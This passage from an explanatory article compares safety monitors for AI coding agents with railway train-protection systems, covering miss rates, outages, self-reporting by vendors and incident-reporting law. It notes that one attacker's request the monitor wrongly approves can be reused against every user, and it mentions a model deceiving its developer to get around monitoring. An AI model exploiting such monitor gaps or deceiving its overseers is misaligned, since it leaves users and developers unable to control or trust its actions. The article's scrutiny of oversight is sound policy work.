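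However, most of the evidence comes from people answering a series of routine requests, rather than reviewing a plan or a rare, important change. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's incident was also reviewing, but he or she had a stake in the project, and the proposal stood out.

A monitor also concentrates risk, because a single flaw affects everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas careless users make different mistakes. An attacker who finds a request that the monitor wrongly approves can try it on all of its users. Railways accept similar risk when they install the same equipment everywhere, but they test it far more first, and a supplier that finds a dangerous fault has to tell every railroad that uses the product.

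The monitors' makers don't claim that people are unnecessary. In OpenAI's account of how it runs its coding agent, the monitor approves some high-risk actions only when the user has clearly authorized them. People still have the important job of saying what they want clearly enough for a monitor to enforce it. In the US crew-size dispute, the railroads may have been right that a second person rarely prevents an accident, but they still had to account for everything that person did. Neither AI company has published a comparable list of what users catch when they approve actions by hand.

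### Who reports the failures

Nearly all the detection rates above come from the companies that sell the monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate and the January incident, but they choose what to measure and when to publish.

The railway record is imperfect, since some of the US data on outages are also reported voluntarily. Still, the regulator reports that PTC failed to start on about 1,130 trains in 2023. Anthropic's documentation lists several ways a check can end without a verdict, but not how often any of them happens. The companies also don't say how many actions have run unchecked during an outage, or how many harmful actions their monitors have approved in customers' work.

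Existing laws wouldn't fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A weekend-long monitor outage that caused no harm wouldn't qualify. Railroads learned a lot from harmless failures of that kind, because a fault that leaves a train unprotected produces the same record whether or not the train crashes.
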